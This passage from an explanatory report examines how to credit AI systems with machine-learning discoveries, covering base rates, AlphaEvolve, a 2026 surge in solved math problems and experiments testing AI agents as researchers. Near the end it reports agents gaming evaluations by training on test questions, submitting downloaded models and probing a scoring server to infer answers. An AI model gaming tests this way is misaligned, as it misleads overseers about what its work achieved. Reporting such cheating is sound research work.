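The middle rule is therefore the most natural reading of "discovered by an AI system", since it gives a machine credit on the same terms as a student. The strict rule would deny most students credit for their discoveries, and the lenient rule would credit any fast computer that a project needed. Judges should still score each advance under all three rules, because the forecasters of 2024 could have had any of them in mind.

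### A worked example

In this invented example, a company finds a way in 2028 to train large language models with a third of the usual compute. It saves a copy of the model every day, compares the two latest copies, and spends most of the next day's training on texts that the model has just begun to predict better.

| Step | What the log shows | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | 3 March: a researcher writes, "Make pretraining cheaper. Start with the data." | Person |
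| Having the idea | 10 March: after 140 failed ideas, an agent going through old runs notices that models learn most from texts they have just begun to predict better | AI |
| Designing the test | 11 March: the agent plans a comparison with randomly chosen texts; the researcher adds a check for duplicates | Both |
| Running it | 11–29 March: agents train 900 small models and report a saving of 18% | AI |
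| Verifying the result | 2 April: a second team repeats the test on new data and finds a saving of 10% | People |
| Seeing that it matters | 9 April: the agent ranks the method seventh of twelve; the researcher suspects that the saving grows with model size and wins the budget for a large run, which succeeds in June | Person |

The advance fails the strict rule, because people did three of the steps and part of a fourth.

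It passes the middle rule, though one of the judges might object because the method saved only 10% until April, which could make the researcher's hunch about larger models look like the decisive idea. Credit depends on what competent teams lacked. Many teams routinely try small improvements on larger models, but none had this method, so the credit goes to the agent.

Applying the lenient rule requires guessing what would have happened without AI. The researcher thinks people would have taken two years to work through the 140 failures. In November, five months after the successful run, a rival company publishes a similar method that its own staff thought of. Five months is less than the six-month minimum, but the rival's AI agents wrote the code and ran the experiments. The rival would also have been slower without AI, so the advance probably passes.

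A small change to the log can reverse a verdict. If the instruction of 3 March had been "See whether the model learns more from texts it has just begun to predict better", the researcher would have had the idea, and the advance would fail the middle rule even if every later line stayed the same.

### Shared and fractional credit

A yes or no seems crude for a project like this, and judges could instead give the AI system a fraction of the credit. Judges who agree about who did what could still give different fractions, because they may weight the steps differently. In the invented log, the AI system gets 1 for the idea, 1 for running the test, 0.5 for the design and 0 for the other three steps. Its share is 2.5/6, or 0.42, if all six steps have equal weight. The share rises to 0.65 if the idea has half the weight and the other steps a tenth each. It falls to 0.25 if choosing the problem and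 seeing that the result matters have 0.3 each and the other steps a tenth each.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit without using weights. It considers every order in which the contributors could have joined the project and gives each one the average of what it added on joining. If the advance needed both the people and the AI system, whichever joined second completed it, so each gets half. But each would also get half if the AI system had only written indispensable code, so the method does not capture the distinction the judges care about.

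Adding up the fractions also hides how the work was divided. A total of 4 could mean that AI systems made four of the advances alone, or that they did 40% of the work on each of the ten. The fractions should therefore accompany the whole-number count, not replace it. Judges should also record the share of credit separately from their own uncertainty, because a score of 0.6 could mean either that the AI system did 60% of the work or that there is a 60% chance that it had the idea.

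Credit is harder to divide when people have taught the system how to judge ideas. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) describes an example from biologist Iain Cheeseman's laboratory. A doctoral student, Matteo Di Bernardo, studied how Cheeseman interprets groups of related genes, including what makes a finding interesting to him, and built a Claude-based system that works the same way. Cheeseman says it consistently catches things he missed.

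An AI company could similarly write its best researcher's habits into its agents' instructions. Under the middle rule, the system should still get credit for an idea the researcher missed, just as a student does after years of training from a supervisor. It should not get credit if the instructions already contained the idea.

### Independent rediscovery

If people and an AI system make the same discovery independently, the judges need a rule about who was first. The publication date is easy to check, but using it rewards whoever announces early. In the ART case, it would favour Anthropic, which published before anyone knew what the system does, over a team that was still working on it. A better rule would credit whoever has the earliest dated record that an outsider can verify, and mark the advance as shared if the two records are less than, say, three months apart.

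The judges also have to check that the AI system worked independently. A language model is trained on far more of the literature than any researcher has read, and an idea that looks new may come from an obscure paper in its training data. According to Newsroom America, a mathematician has accused OpenAI's models of using some of his work without credit. Searching the training data would help settle such complaints, although it might miss an idea that the original author had worded very differently.

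### Why companies might exaggerate or play down the AI's part

Anthropic made bolder claims about its own agents over the course of 2026. In February Jonah Cool, its head of life sciences partnerships, presented them as a way to take over slow analysis so that people could make the discoveries (Fortune, *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, 2026). Some months later Zubair Jandali, who leads the company's marketing and sales in healthcare and life sciences, said in a talk covered by R&D World that "Claude can run the work". In September Anthropic used the phrase "autonomously discovered".

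The models improved over those months, so the change may be justified. But a company that sells AI agents earns more if customers think the agents can make discoveries alone. Anthropic also writes more modestly in the September announcement that it wants agents to "collaborate with humans in every step of the process".

Companies and researchers also have reasons to play down what the AI system did. US patent law requires a human inventor, so a company seeking a patent has to stress what its staff contributed. A company that fears regulation of automated AI research may prefer to call its agents assistants. Researchers, whose careers depend on having good ideas, may remember an agent's suggestion as their own. It is hard to say whether companies will overstate or understate the AI system's role overall, and the answer could differ between companies. Judges could compare what a company told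 its customers with what it told the patent office, because it had reason to exaggerate the AI system's role to the former and its staff's role to the latter.

### The records a judge would need

| Record | What it would help to settle | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompts and instruction files | Whether a person supplied the idea | The AI company or the research team |
| Complete agent logs, including failed runs | When the idea appeared, and how much people filtered the results | The AI company or the research team |
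| Dated drafts, notebooks and messages | What people already knew | The researchers and their employers |
| Code history | Who designed and ran each test | The research team |
| Training data | Whether the model had read the idea somewhere | The AI company |
| Outside test results | Whether the finding is correct | The laboratory that did the tests |

The failed runs matter because people may have picked out the successful one. If a team runs twenty searches and publishes the one that found something, the log of that search alone makes the AI system look much more perceptive than it was.

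For a machine-learning advance, the developer and the research team will often be the same company, which would hold nearly everything in the table. The ART dispute had a similar imbalance. Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, so some of the evidence for his priority was on a service that Anthropic runs. Anthropic said its biologists could not see it, which is plausible, but outsiders cannot verify this.

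Some of the tools for better records already exist. Anthropic (2026) says its Claude Science app produces "auditable artifacts". Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, envisages research in which scientists choose the experiments and an AI system records the hypothesis behind each result. Outside laboratories can also hold evidence. Adaptyv, which runs an automated laboratory, tested proteins that Claude had designed and is releasing the sequences and results on an open platform. This lets others check that the proteins work, but it doesn't establish how much help Claude had in designing them.

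The sealed descriptions that companies could deposit should therefore include prompts and logs. If a company doesn't want to hand these over, it could publish a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. When the company later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has changed the file since. Matching hashes don't prove that the company kept every file, so the auditor would also need billing or computing records to check for missing runs.

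Judges who rely only on documents, even complete logs, will tend to give AI systems too much credit, because an agent's work leaves a written trace, while a researcher may have an idea away from the computer or mention it only in conversation. Judges should therefore also interview the people involved, preferably within weeks of the discovery. If a company refuses to provide the records, the judges should mark the advance as unknown and publish the count as a range, such as three to five.

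## Past cases of machine-made discoveries as a base rate

Computer programs found several machine-learning methods before 2025, mostly through automated search. A forecaster can start by counting how many of those methods were important enough for a top-ten list.

### How automated search works

In an automated search, people define a set of candidates, called the search space, and a way to score them. A program then proposes candidates, tests them, keeps the best and uses the results to decide what to try next.

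Engineers who want a better image classifier might allow three options each for the number of layers, layer width and filter size, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 candidates. A search program would then train each network briefly and score it on images left out of its training. Real search spaces can contain billions of candidates, so the program can test only a tiny fraction. One common approach, called evolution, is to copy a good candidate, change it slightly and keep the copy if it scores better.

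In these cases, people choose the problem and the test, and the program finds the winning candidate. Whether the program also supplied the decisive idea depends on how much the engineers built into the search space. One way to check is to test candidates picked at random from the same space. If they do almost as well as the winner, most of the credit belongs to the people who designed the space.

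### Searches from 2016 to 2024

Neural architecture search applies this method to the design of networks. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one network to write descriptions of other networks, and rewarded it when those networks did well. They tested 12,800 designs on a standard set of small images, using 800 graphics processors. The best had an error rate of 3.65%, about a tenth of a percentage point lower than that of the best comparable human design. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar ran the random check and found that random search did about as well as a leading search method, so people deserved much of the credit for these designs.

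The best-known product of architecture search is EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers that Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le published in 2019. Its largest version matched the best existing network while being 8.4 times smaller, and engineers used the family widely. But the search found only the smallest version. Tan and Le produced the larger ones with their own rule for increasing depth, width and image resolution together, which was the paper's main idea.

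Swish was more central to the field. It is an activation function, a simple formula that a network applies to each number passing through a layer. In 2017 Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le had a program combine basic operations into thousands of such formulas. The best was x · sigmoid(βx), where the sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and β is adjustable. Replacing the usual function with Swish raised accuracy on a large image test by 0.9 percentage points for one network and 0.6 for another.

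Swish is the strongest candidate for a machine discovery among the components that engineers adopted before 2025, because many leading language models now use it inside SwiGLU, a component Noam Shazeer introduced in 2020. However, these models generally set β to 1, and people had published that version before the search found it. Shazeer also got nearly identical results with a human-made function in place of Swish. Swish therefore probably fails the middle rule, which requires the AI system to supply the decisive idea.

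In AutoML-Zero, a Google project from 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues started with empty programs and used an evolutionary search to fill them with basic mathematical operations. The search reinvented a small neural network and the standard way of training it, along with some refinements that people already used. This showed that a search could find a learning algorithm without much human guidance, but the tasks were tiny and engineers didn't adopt the resulting algorithms.

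A later Google search started from a good human method and produced Lion, an optimizer, in 2023. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of examples. The gradient, g, gives the direction in which each parameter should move, and Lion also keeps a running average of past gradients, m. For each parameter w, it does the following:

1. Mix the old average with the new gradient: c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g.
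2. Move the parameter by a fixed amount in the direction that c indicates, and shrink it slightly: w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw).
3. Update the average at a different rate: m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g.

Here η sets the step size and λ sets the amount of shrinkage. Because the rule uses only the sign of c, it needs one running average per parameter, while the popular optimizer Adam needs two. Xiangning Chen and colleagues reported that Lion cut the compute for training one type of image model by up to a factor of five, but its advantage on language models was much smaller. They also had to simplify the program the search produced.

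Google used Lion in a system that predicts clicks on search ads, and MosaicML used it to train an open language model, MPT-7B. But Lion did not become the standard optimizer. Most leading language models with published recipes use a version of Adam or, more recently, Muon, both of which people designed.

People had to specify the building blocks in all these searches. A 2024 project called DiscoPOP used a language model instead. Chris Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write loss functions for preference training, the formulas that penalise a model when it favours an answer that people liked less. Their program trained a model with each formula and reported its score to GPT-4, which then proposed another. The best of about a hundred formulas blended two known losses, in proportions that depended on how strongly the model already preferred one answer. It matched or beat the standard human-made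 loss on several tests, but no leading model is known to use it.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind agent, combines a language model's freedom to write code with an evolutionary search. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version of it.
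2. AlphaEvolve selects one earlier version to improve and several others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. Gemini language models propose changes to the code. A small, fast model supplies many ideas and a larger one supplies occasional better ones.
4. AlphaEvolve runs the new version, starting with easy tests so that it can drop bad ideas cheaply.
5. It stores the result in a database, and the loop begins again.

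AlphaEvolve can improve programs that themselves search for solutions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, give the example of finding a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. An ordinary search adds and removes links one at a time. AlphaEvolve instead writes a program that looks for good networks, runs it for perhaps 100 seconds and scores it by the best network it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of networks. On one fairly simple problem, beating the best published result cost a few dollars in language-model fees.

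Google has used AlphaEvolve's results in its own systems. The first was a formula for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle, and assigning jobs better leaves fewer machines in this state. AlphaEvolve tested formulas in a simulator and found one that fits on a single line. After Google deployed it across its data centres, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

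AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, which the chip has to split into smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the tile size that made one important piece of software 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did. That software accounts for only around a twentieth of the training time, so the total time fell by 1%. The work took days, whereas engineers had previously needed months.

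AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a method of moving data around a chip efficiently, by 32% for one widely used model. It found unnecessary bits to remove from a chip design, though other design software later found them independently. Google has since made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers, according to Tamulevičius, a Google engineer.

The tile rule is the clearest public case of a leading model whose training uses something an AI system found. It probably passes the middle rule, because the engineers supplied the problem and the score but not the tile rule itself. But it is far too small for a top-ten list. Cutting training time by 1% is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.01, while Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's gain at 352. Matching the transformer would take about 580 improvements of 1%, multiplied together.

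A company could in principle find 580 such improvements, and together they would matter a great deal. But each would be a separate, small advance, so nearly all of them would fall outside a question about the ten most important advances.

The main limit is that AlphaEvolve needs a score that can be computed automatically. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need experiments by hand, and Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes performed poorly without a smooth score to improve step by step. Computing the score can involve training a model, but Novikov and colleagues describe budgets of around 100 hours of computing per candidate, which is enough to test a small model but not a large one.

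### Newer methods, and what leading models use

DiscoRL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in *Nature* in 2025, searched for a reinforcement-learning rule, the formula an agent uses to change its behaviour after a success or failure. Many agents played games and learned by a rule that a second network produced. The researchers' program adjusted that network to make the agents learn better. The rule it found on 57 Atari games beat the leading human-designed rules on those games and also worked well on games outside the search.

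DiscoRL is a better candidate for a top-ten list than the tile rule, because a general learning rule could change how engineers train many kinds of model. But the evidence for it so far comes from games and similar simulated worlds, and no leading language model is known to use it.

Two projects from the autumn of 2026 went further and had an agent change the training process while it was running. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to watch a network learn and rewrite the optimizer's code. On image and language tasks without a tuned recipe, this did at least as well as the best existing recipe. *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (doubleAI, 2026) describes an agent that reads the network's internal state and can change its data, objective, optimizer or design. The company tried this on nanochat, a small open-source language model. Neither approach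 is known to have produced a leading model.

These agents could also make credit harder to assign. If every company adopted reactive optimizers, a council would probably list the reactive optimizer as the advance, which people invented. The agent might write a thousand clever update rules, each for a single training run, without adding anything to the count. A forecaster who expects AI systems to do much of the inventing should still allow for a low discovery share.

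Companies may already be using more important machine discoveries in secret. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI published on how badly 13 of its models predict code they have not seen, measured on a logarithmic scale. This measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

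Something important clearly changed at OpenAI, and AI systems may have helped. But better data, more compute or a human idea could produce the same curve, and the curve doesn't show who found the methods behind it. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have publicly named a major method that an AI system invented in 2026 and that a leading model uses. Companies are secretive, so this is only weak evidence that no such methods exist.

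### A base rate of zero in ten

None of the ten advances on the panel's list for 2017–2024 was a machine discovery under the middle rule. People had the decisive ideas for all ten, including the transformer and scaling laws. People also designed AlphaFold 2, the entry most likely to cause confusion because it is an AI system that predicts things biologists did not know. Other ways of ranking hardly change the result. Ranking by compute saved adds more techniques that people invented, and ranking by adoption adds SwiGLU, whose machine-found part was neither new nor essential.

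A record of zero in ten doesn't mean the chance is zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The chance that an AI system discovers any given advance is then (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8%, and the expected number in the next ten is 0.83.

The rule also gives a probability for each count, if the forecaster treats the true rate as unknown and every rate as equally likely before looking at the record:

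| Machine discoveries in the next ten | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 52% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 or more | 4% |

In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave roughly even odds that AI systems would discover four or more of the main advances of 2025–2030. They were either ignoring the record of past machine-made discoveries or, more likely, expecting the future to be very different from it.

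The base-rate calculation assumes that the chance of a machine-made discovery stays the same from 2017 to 2030, but the systems have changed. The architecture search of 2016 could only rearrange parts that people had given it. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, could change 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of attempts from a language model. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of attempts. A record that consists mainly of the older systems is therefore weak evidence of what the systems of 2029 will find.

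Giving more weight to recent years would help, but it would leave very few cases to count, and some of the latest may not have been recognized yet.

### What happened in mathematics

Base rates can fail badly when the discoverer changes, as they did in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months to early December 2026, 32 were resolved. The previous record for a whole year was four, and fewer than 32 were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025.

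A forecaster who relied on that history in the spring of 2026 would have predicted less than half a problem for the next six months, since the average was less than one a year. That forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 70. Even a forecaster who assumed the record year's pace would have predicted only two.

Counting mentions is an objective way to rank problems, but it measures fame, which also depends on a problem's age and how easy it is to explain. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead ranks problems by combining language models' judgements of which problem in a pair is more important. In October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count apparent proofs for 90 of the ProofAtlas 500 (18%) in that release. The sudden change therefore appears whether problems are ranked by fame or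 by judged importance.

The AI systems also did more than search for examples. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's release. Most of the other results were general proofs, which an AlphaEvolve-style search for better examples would not produce by itself. This strengthens the comparison with machine learning, because inventing a training method also requires more than trying variants.

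A top-ten list contains only advances that somebody made, so the figure to compare with it is the share of the 32 solutions that came from AI systems. The 32% is the share of a fixed list of 100 problems that was solved, including problems that nobody solved, so it does not convert into about three advances in ten. If people working alone had continued at their old pace, they would have solved less than one of the 32. Nearly all of the solutions therefore depended on AI, and the equivalent discovery share under the lenient rule would be close to ten out of ten.

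The share under the middle rule could be lower because, as djbinder notes, some of the recent solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance. For example, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, settled the Riemann hypothesis while working with internal Claude models. Someone would have to go through the records of each proof to determine who had the decisive idea.

### How far the comparison holds

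Mathematicians can check a proof with little effort. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete certificate from Lean, a program that checks every step. One paper in the release, about the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long, but a person needs to read only the nine-line formal statement. Checking is not always this easy, and OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Still, an AI system can try thousands of problems and use software to reject many of the mistakes.

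Finding the proofs was also cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. The model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or one in eleven. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent roughly $1,100 to $11,000 per solved problem.

An attempt to invent a training method can cost that much without producing anything useful. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent one, and the better result achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human-made method. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless change could look good by chance. Chance can't affect a proof checker's result in this way. Even when a method works on a small model, someone still has to pay for a much larger run to find out whether the gain holds at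 that scale.

Another difference is that people had already posed the mathematical problems. djbinder could list 100 because mathematicians had been discussing them for years. On the panel's list for 2017–2024, only AlphaFold 2 clearly solves a problem of this kind, since biologists had been running contests in predicting protein shapes since 1994. The transformer improved scores on existing translation tests, but it mattered mostly for uses that nobody had specified. Few-shot prompting didn't solve a famous open problem. Researchers noticed that a large model could learn a task from examples in its prompt, and then realised how useful that was.

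AI systems that are excellent at solving stated problems could be much worse at finding the right problem. Tao (2026), a mathematician who also worked on AlphaEvolve's problems, points out that anyone can come up with endless open questions, such as the value of a very distant digit of pi, but very few deserve attention. Tao also worries that AI systems are using up the good questions faster than people can replace them. Some of the 32 solutions may therefore come from a one-time clearing of problems that had built up over decades, and machine learning has no comparable list of famous unsolved problems.

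Another difference between the two fields is that a theorem can be a great advance in mathematics without any practical use, whereas a great advance in machine learning has to be useful to engineers. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results in OpenAI's release, though he expects the ideas behind them to become useful in time.

In other ways, machine learning is the easier field. A training method that saves only 5% is still useful, whereas a proof with one missing step may be worth little. Engineers can also measure how well a model predicts text after every change, which provides the smooth score that AlphaEvolve needs for its search. Much of the work on filtering data and speeding up software fits this description. AI companies also have enormous computing power and a strong financial reason to use some of it for automated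 research.

AI systems will therefore probably take over the parts of machine learning where progress is easy to measure well before they regularly produce an idea like few-shot prompting. The share of advances they discover could rise quickly if a council ranks advances by adoption or compute saved, and the record of machine-made discoveries in mathematics is a fairly good guide to that case. If a panel instead looks for ideas that opened up new problems, the old base rate should hold for longer.

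The length of the period also limits how far the count can rise. For example, suppose machine learning changes at the start of 2028 as abruptly as mathematics did in 2026, and the ten advances are spread evenly over the six years. If AI systems discover none of the advances before the change and nine in ten after it, the expected count is 4.5, even though they make most of the advances in the last three years. If the change comes at the start of 2030, the expected count is only 1.5.

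## Experiments that test AI systems as researchers

Whether machine learning changes as abruptly as mathematics did depends partly on how well AI systems can already do machine-learning research. Since 2024, several teams have tested AI systems on parts of this work, from choosing an idea to writing the paper, usually comparing them with people.

### Predicting which idea will work

Research judgement is skill in choosing which problems, ideas and next steps are worth pursuing. It includes telling good ideas from bad ones before spending money on a test. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) measured this by describing pairs of methods from conference papers to a language model, without the results, and asking which method in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks (standard tests). A pair might be two ways of tricking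 a chatbot into breaking its safety rules. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea was newer than the model's training data, so the model could not simply remember the answer.

General-purpose models were bad at this. GPT-4.1 got about 52% right, and other leading models of the time did little better. But GPT-4.1 got 77% right after it was trained on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and given a tool for looking up related papers.

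Groups of five specialists in language processing voted on 45 harder pairs. The majority was right on 22 (48.9%) and the trained model on 29 (64.4%). The gap could be luck on such a small test, and the specialists spent only nine minutes on a typical pair. The 77% is better evidence because it comes from 35 times as many pairs. The model also got 63.6% right on a set of unpublished ideas, some of which an AI system had proposed. A follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), trains much smaller models on pairs from public leaderboards.

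A company could use such a model to decide which of its ideas to test first. But in this experiment someone else had already thought of both ideas and chosen the benchmarks. Better scores are also a poor guide to how important a method will become, as they were for the transformer.

### Choosing the next step

Researchers also need judgement in the middle of a project, when an experiment fails and they have to decide what to try next. *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on Anthropic researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026. The sessions were open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged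 whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. The improvement is probably real, since a 13-point rise is about twice what chance would typically produce with 129 cases.

Anthropic included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. If a researcher made 100 decisions, ten of them bad, a model that improved on six of the ten would score 60%. But if it also did worse on 20 of the other 90, putting it in charge would harm the project. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like and uses it mainly to track progress between models.

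The judging may also favour the model. The judge could see that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, so any flaws in it stayed hidden. The judge, a Claude model, may also rate the kind of suggestion that Claude models make higher. A fairer test would carry out both the researcher's choice and the model's suggestion at randomly chosen moments and compare the results.

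### Carrying out experiments

AI systems are much better at research when someone gives them a goal and a numerical measure of success. The older benchmarks of this kind are now mostly of historical interest. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven research-engineering problems, such as making code for graphics processors run faster. The best agents at the time scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32. In OpenAI's PaperBench, from 2025, agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. The best agent at its launch scored 21%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral training reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1 model.

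The models behind those scores are now far out of date. On CORE-Bench, an easier test in which agents do get the paper's code and data, AI systems reproduced about 20% of results in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later, according to Anthropic. Anthropic also gives each of its new models code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

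A harder test is to have an agent turn a raw language model into a useful one. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four small base models, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. For each base model and each of seven benchmarks, an agent had ten hours on one high-end graphics processor to raise the score. It had to find its own training data on the web and write its own code. The table gives the weighted average scores from March 2026.

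| Small models tested | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models | 7.5% |
| Base models with solved examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Trained by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1% |
| Trained by Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent | 23.2% |
| Developers' own finished versions | 51.1% |

The best agent tripled the base models' score, but putting solved examples in the prompt achieved most of that gain without any training. The agents beat the developers in a few narrow cases. One trained Google's Gemma model to 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google, however, was using one training process to make a good all-round assistant, while the agent was training for a single test. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by submitting a finished model that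 they had downloaded. When Rank and colleagues detected cheating, they gave the run the base model's score.

These scores already understate what agents can do. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that raised PostTrainBench results by organising the agent's work better, for example by keeping a shared record of which datasets had helped. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares agents running on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

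With more time, agents have matched a developer's results on one small model. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked for 104 hours on the 4-billion-parameter base model of Alibaba's Qwen3, which cost about $12,000. They raised its average on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3, while Alibaba's own finished version scored 66.5. On a matching set of tests that the researchers had kept back, the agents' model scored 48.2 and Alibaba's 47.9, so the agents probably had not just tuned the model to the six tasks.

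The agents did this by combining known methods and fixing problems they found through measurement. *Athanor* identifies the lack of variety in the agents' ideas as the clearest limit on their work. An August 2026 case study, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, found a similar limit in an agent that tested about a hundred changes to the design of an image classifier, one at a time. The agent turned a weak network into a strong one on small tests, but it favoured small, safe changes that promised an immediate gain. On a large image test, its design was usable but worse than the best designs. Agents like these could greatly raise the task share without adding to the discovery share.

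### A paper that passed peer review

Other experiments leave the whole project to the AI system. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, starts with a broad topic. It proposes ideas, discards any that look too much like published work, writes code, runs experiments and writes a paper. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (*Nature*, 2026), Lu, Lu and colleagues report submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system but not which ones.

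One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the organisers said they would very likely have accepted it. The researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The other two papers were not good enough.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so one acceptance out of three is below average even for the workshop. Lu and colleagues reviewed the papers themselves and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them.

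The accepted paper was about an idea that had not worked, which suited a workshop on negative results. It was respectable research, but far from an advance that other engineers would adopt. The submissions date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current systems. Lu and colleagues found that an automated reviewer rated papers from newer models higher. This reviewer predicted conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do.

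### Nine agents with one score to improve

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a much stronger result on an AI safety problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on a weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, and measuring how much of its own ability the strong model can still show.

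Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) measures this by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. If W is the weak model's score, C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers, and S is its score after training by the weak model, then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

For example, suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's answers, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

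Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days. They proposed methods, tested them on small models and shared their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after about 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The people were also tuning other researchers' methods, while the agents could try anything. The agents could submit unlimited answers to the server that calculated the PGR. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the experiment, acknowledges that this let the agents tune their methods to the test data.

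Some of the agents cheated. One worked out the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. On programming questions, agents ran the code to see if it worked and ignored the weak teacher. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

How well the methods work on other subjects is therefore a better guide to what the agents found. The researchers took the agents' best two methods, which came from data on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and tried them on mathematics and programming. They adjusted each method's settings but not the method itself. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which is still twice the human result. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on programming.

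Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a large commercial model, using Anthropic's own training systems. It improved performance by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account gives its PGR as 0.78, so it appears that nobody has tried the 0.97 method at this scale. The researchers also suspect that their way of extracting the large model's opinions was too crude. This single failed attempt is weak evidence about what agents can find.

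The agents should get credit for these methods under the middle rule, which assigns it to whoever supplied the decisive idea. People chose the problem and the score and gave each agent a vague starting point, such as giving some training examples more weight than others, but they did not supply the methods. Without the starting points, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and scored less than three times the human baseline, instead of more than four times.

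### Two unpublished research questions

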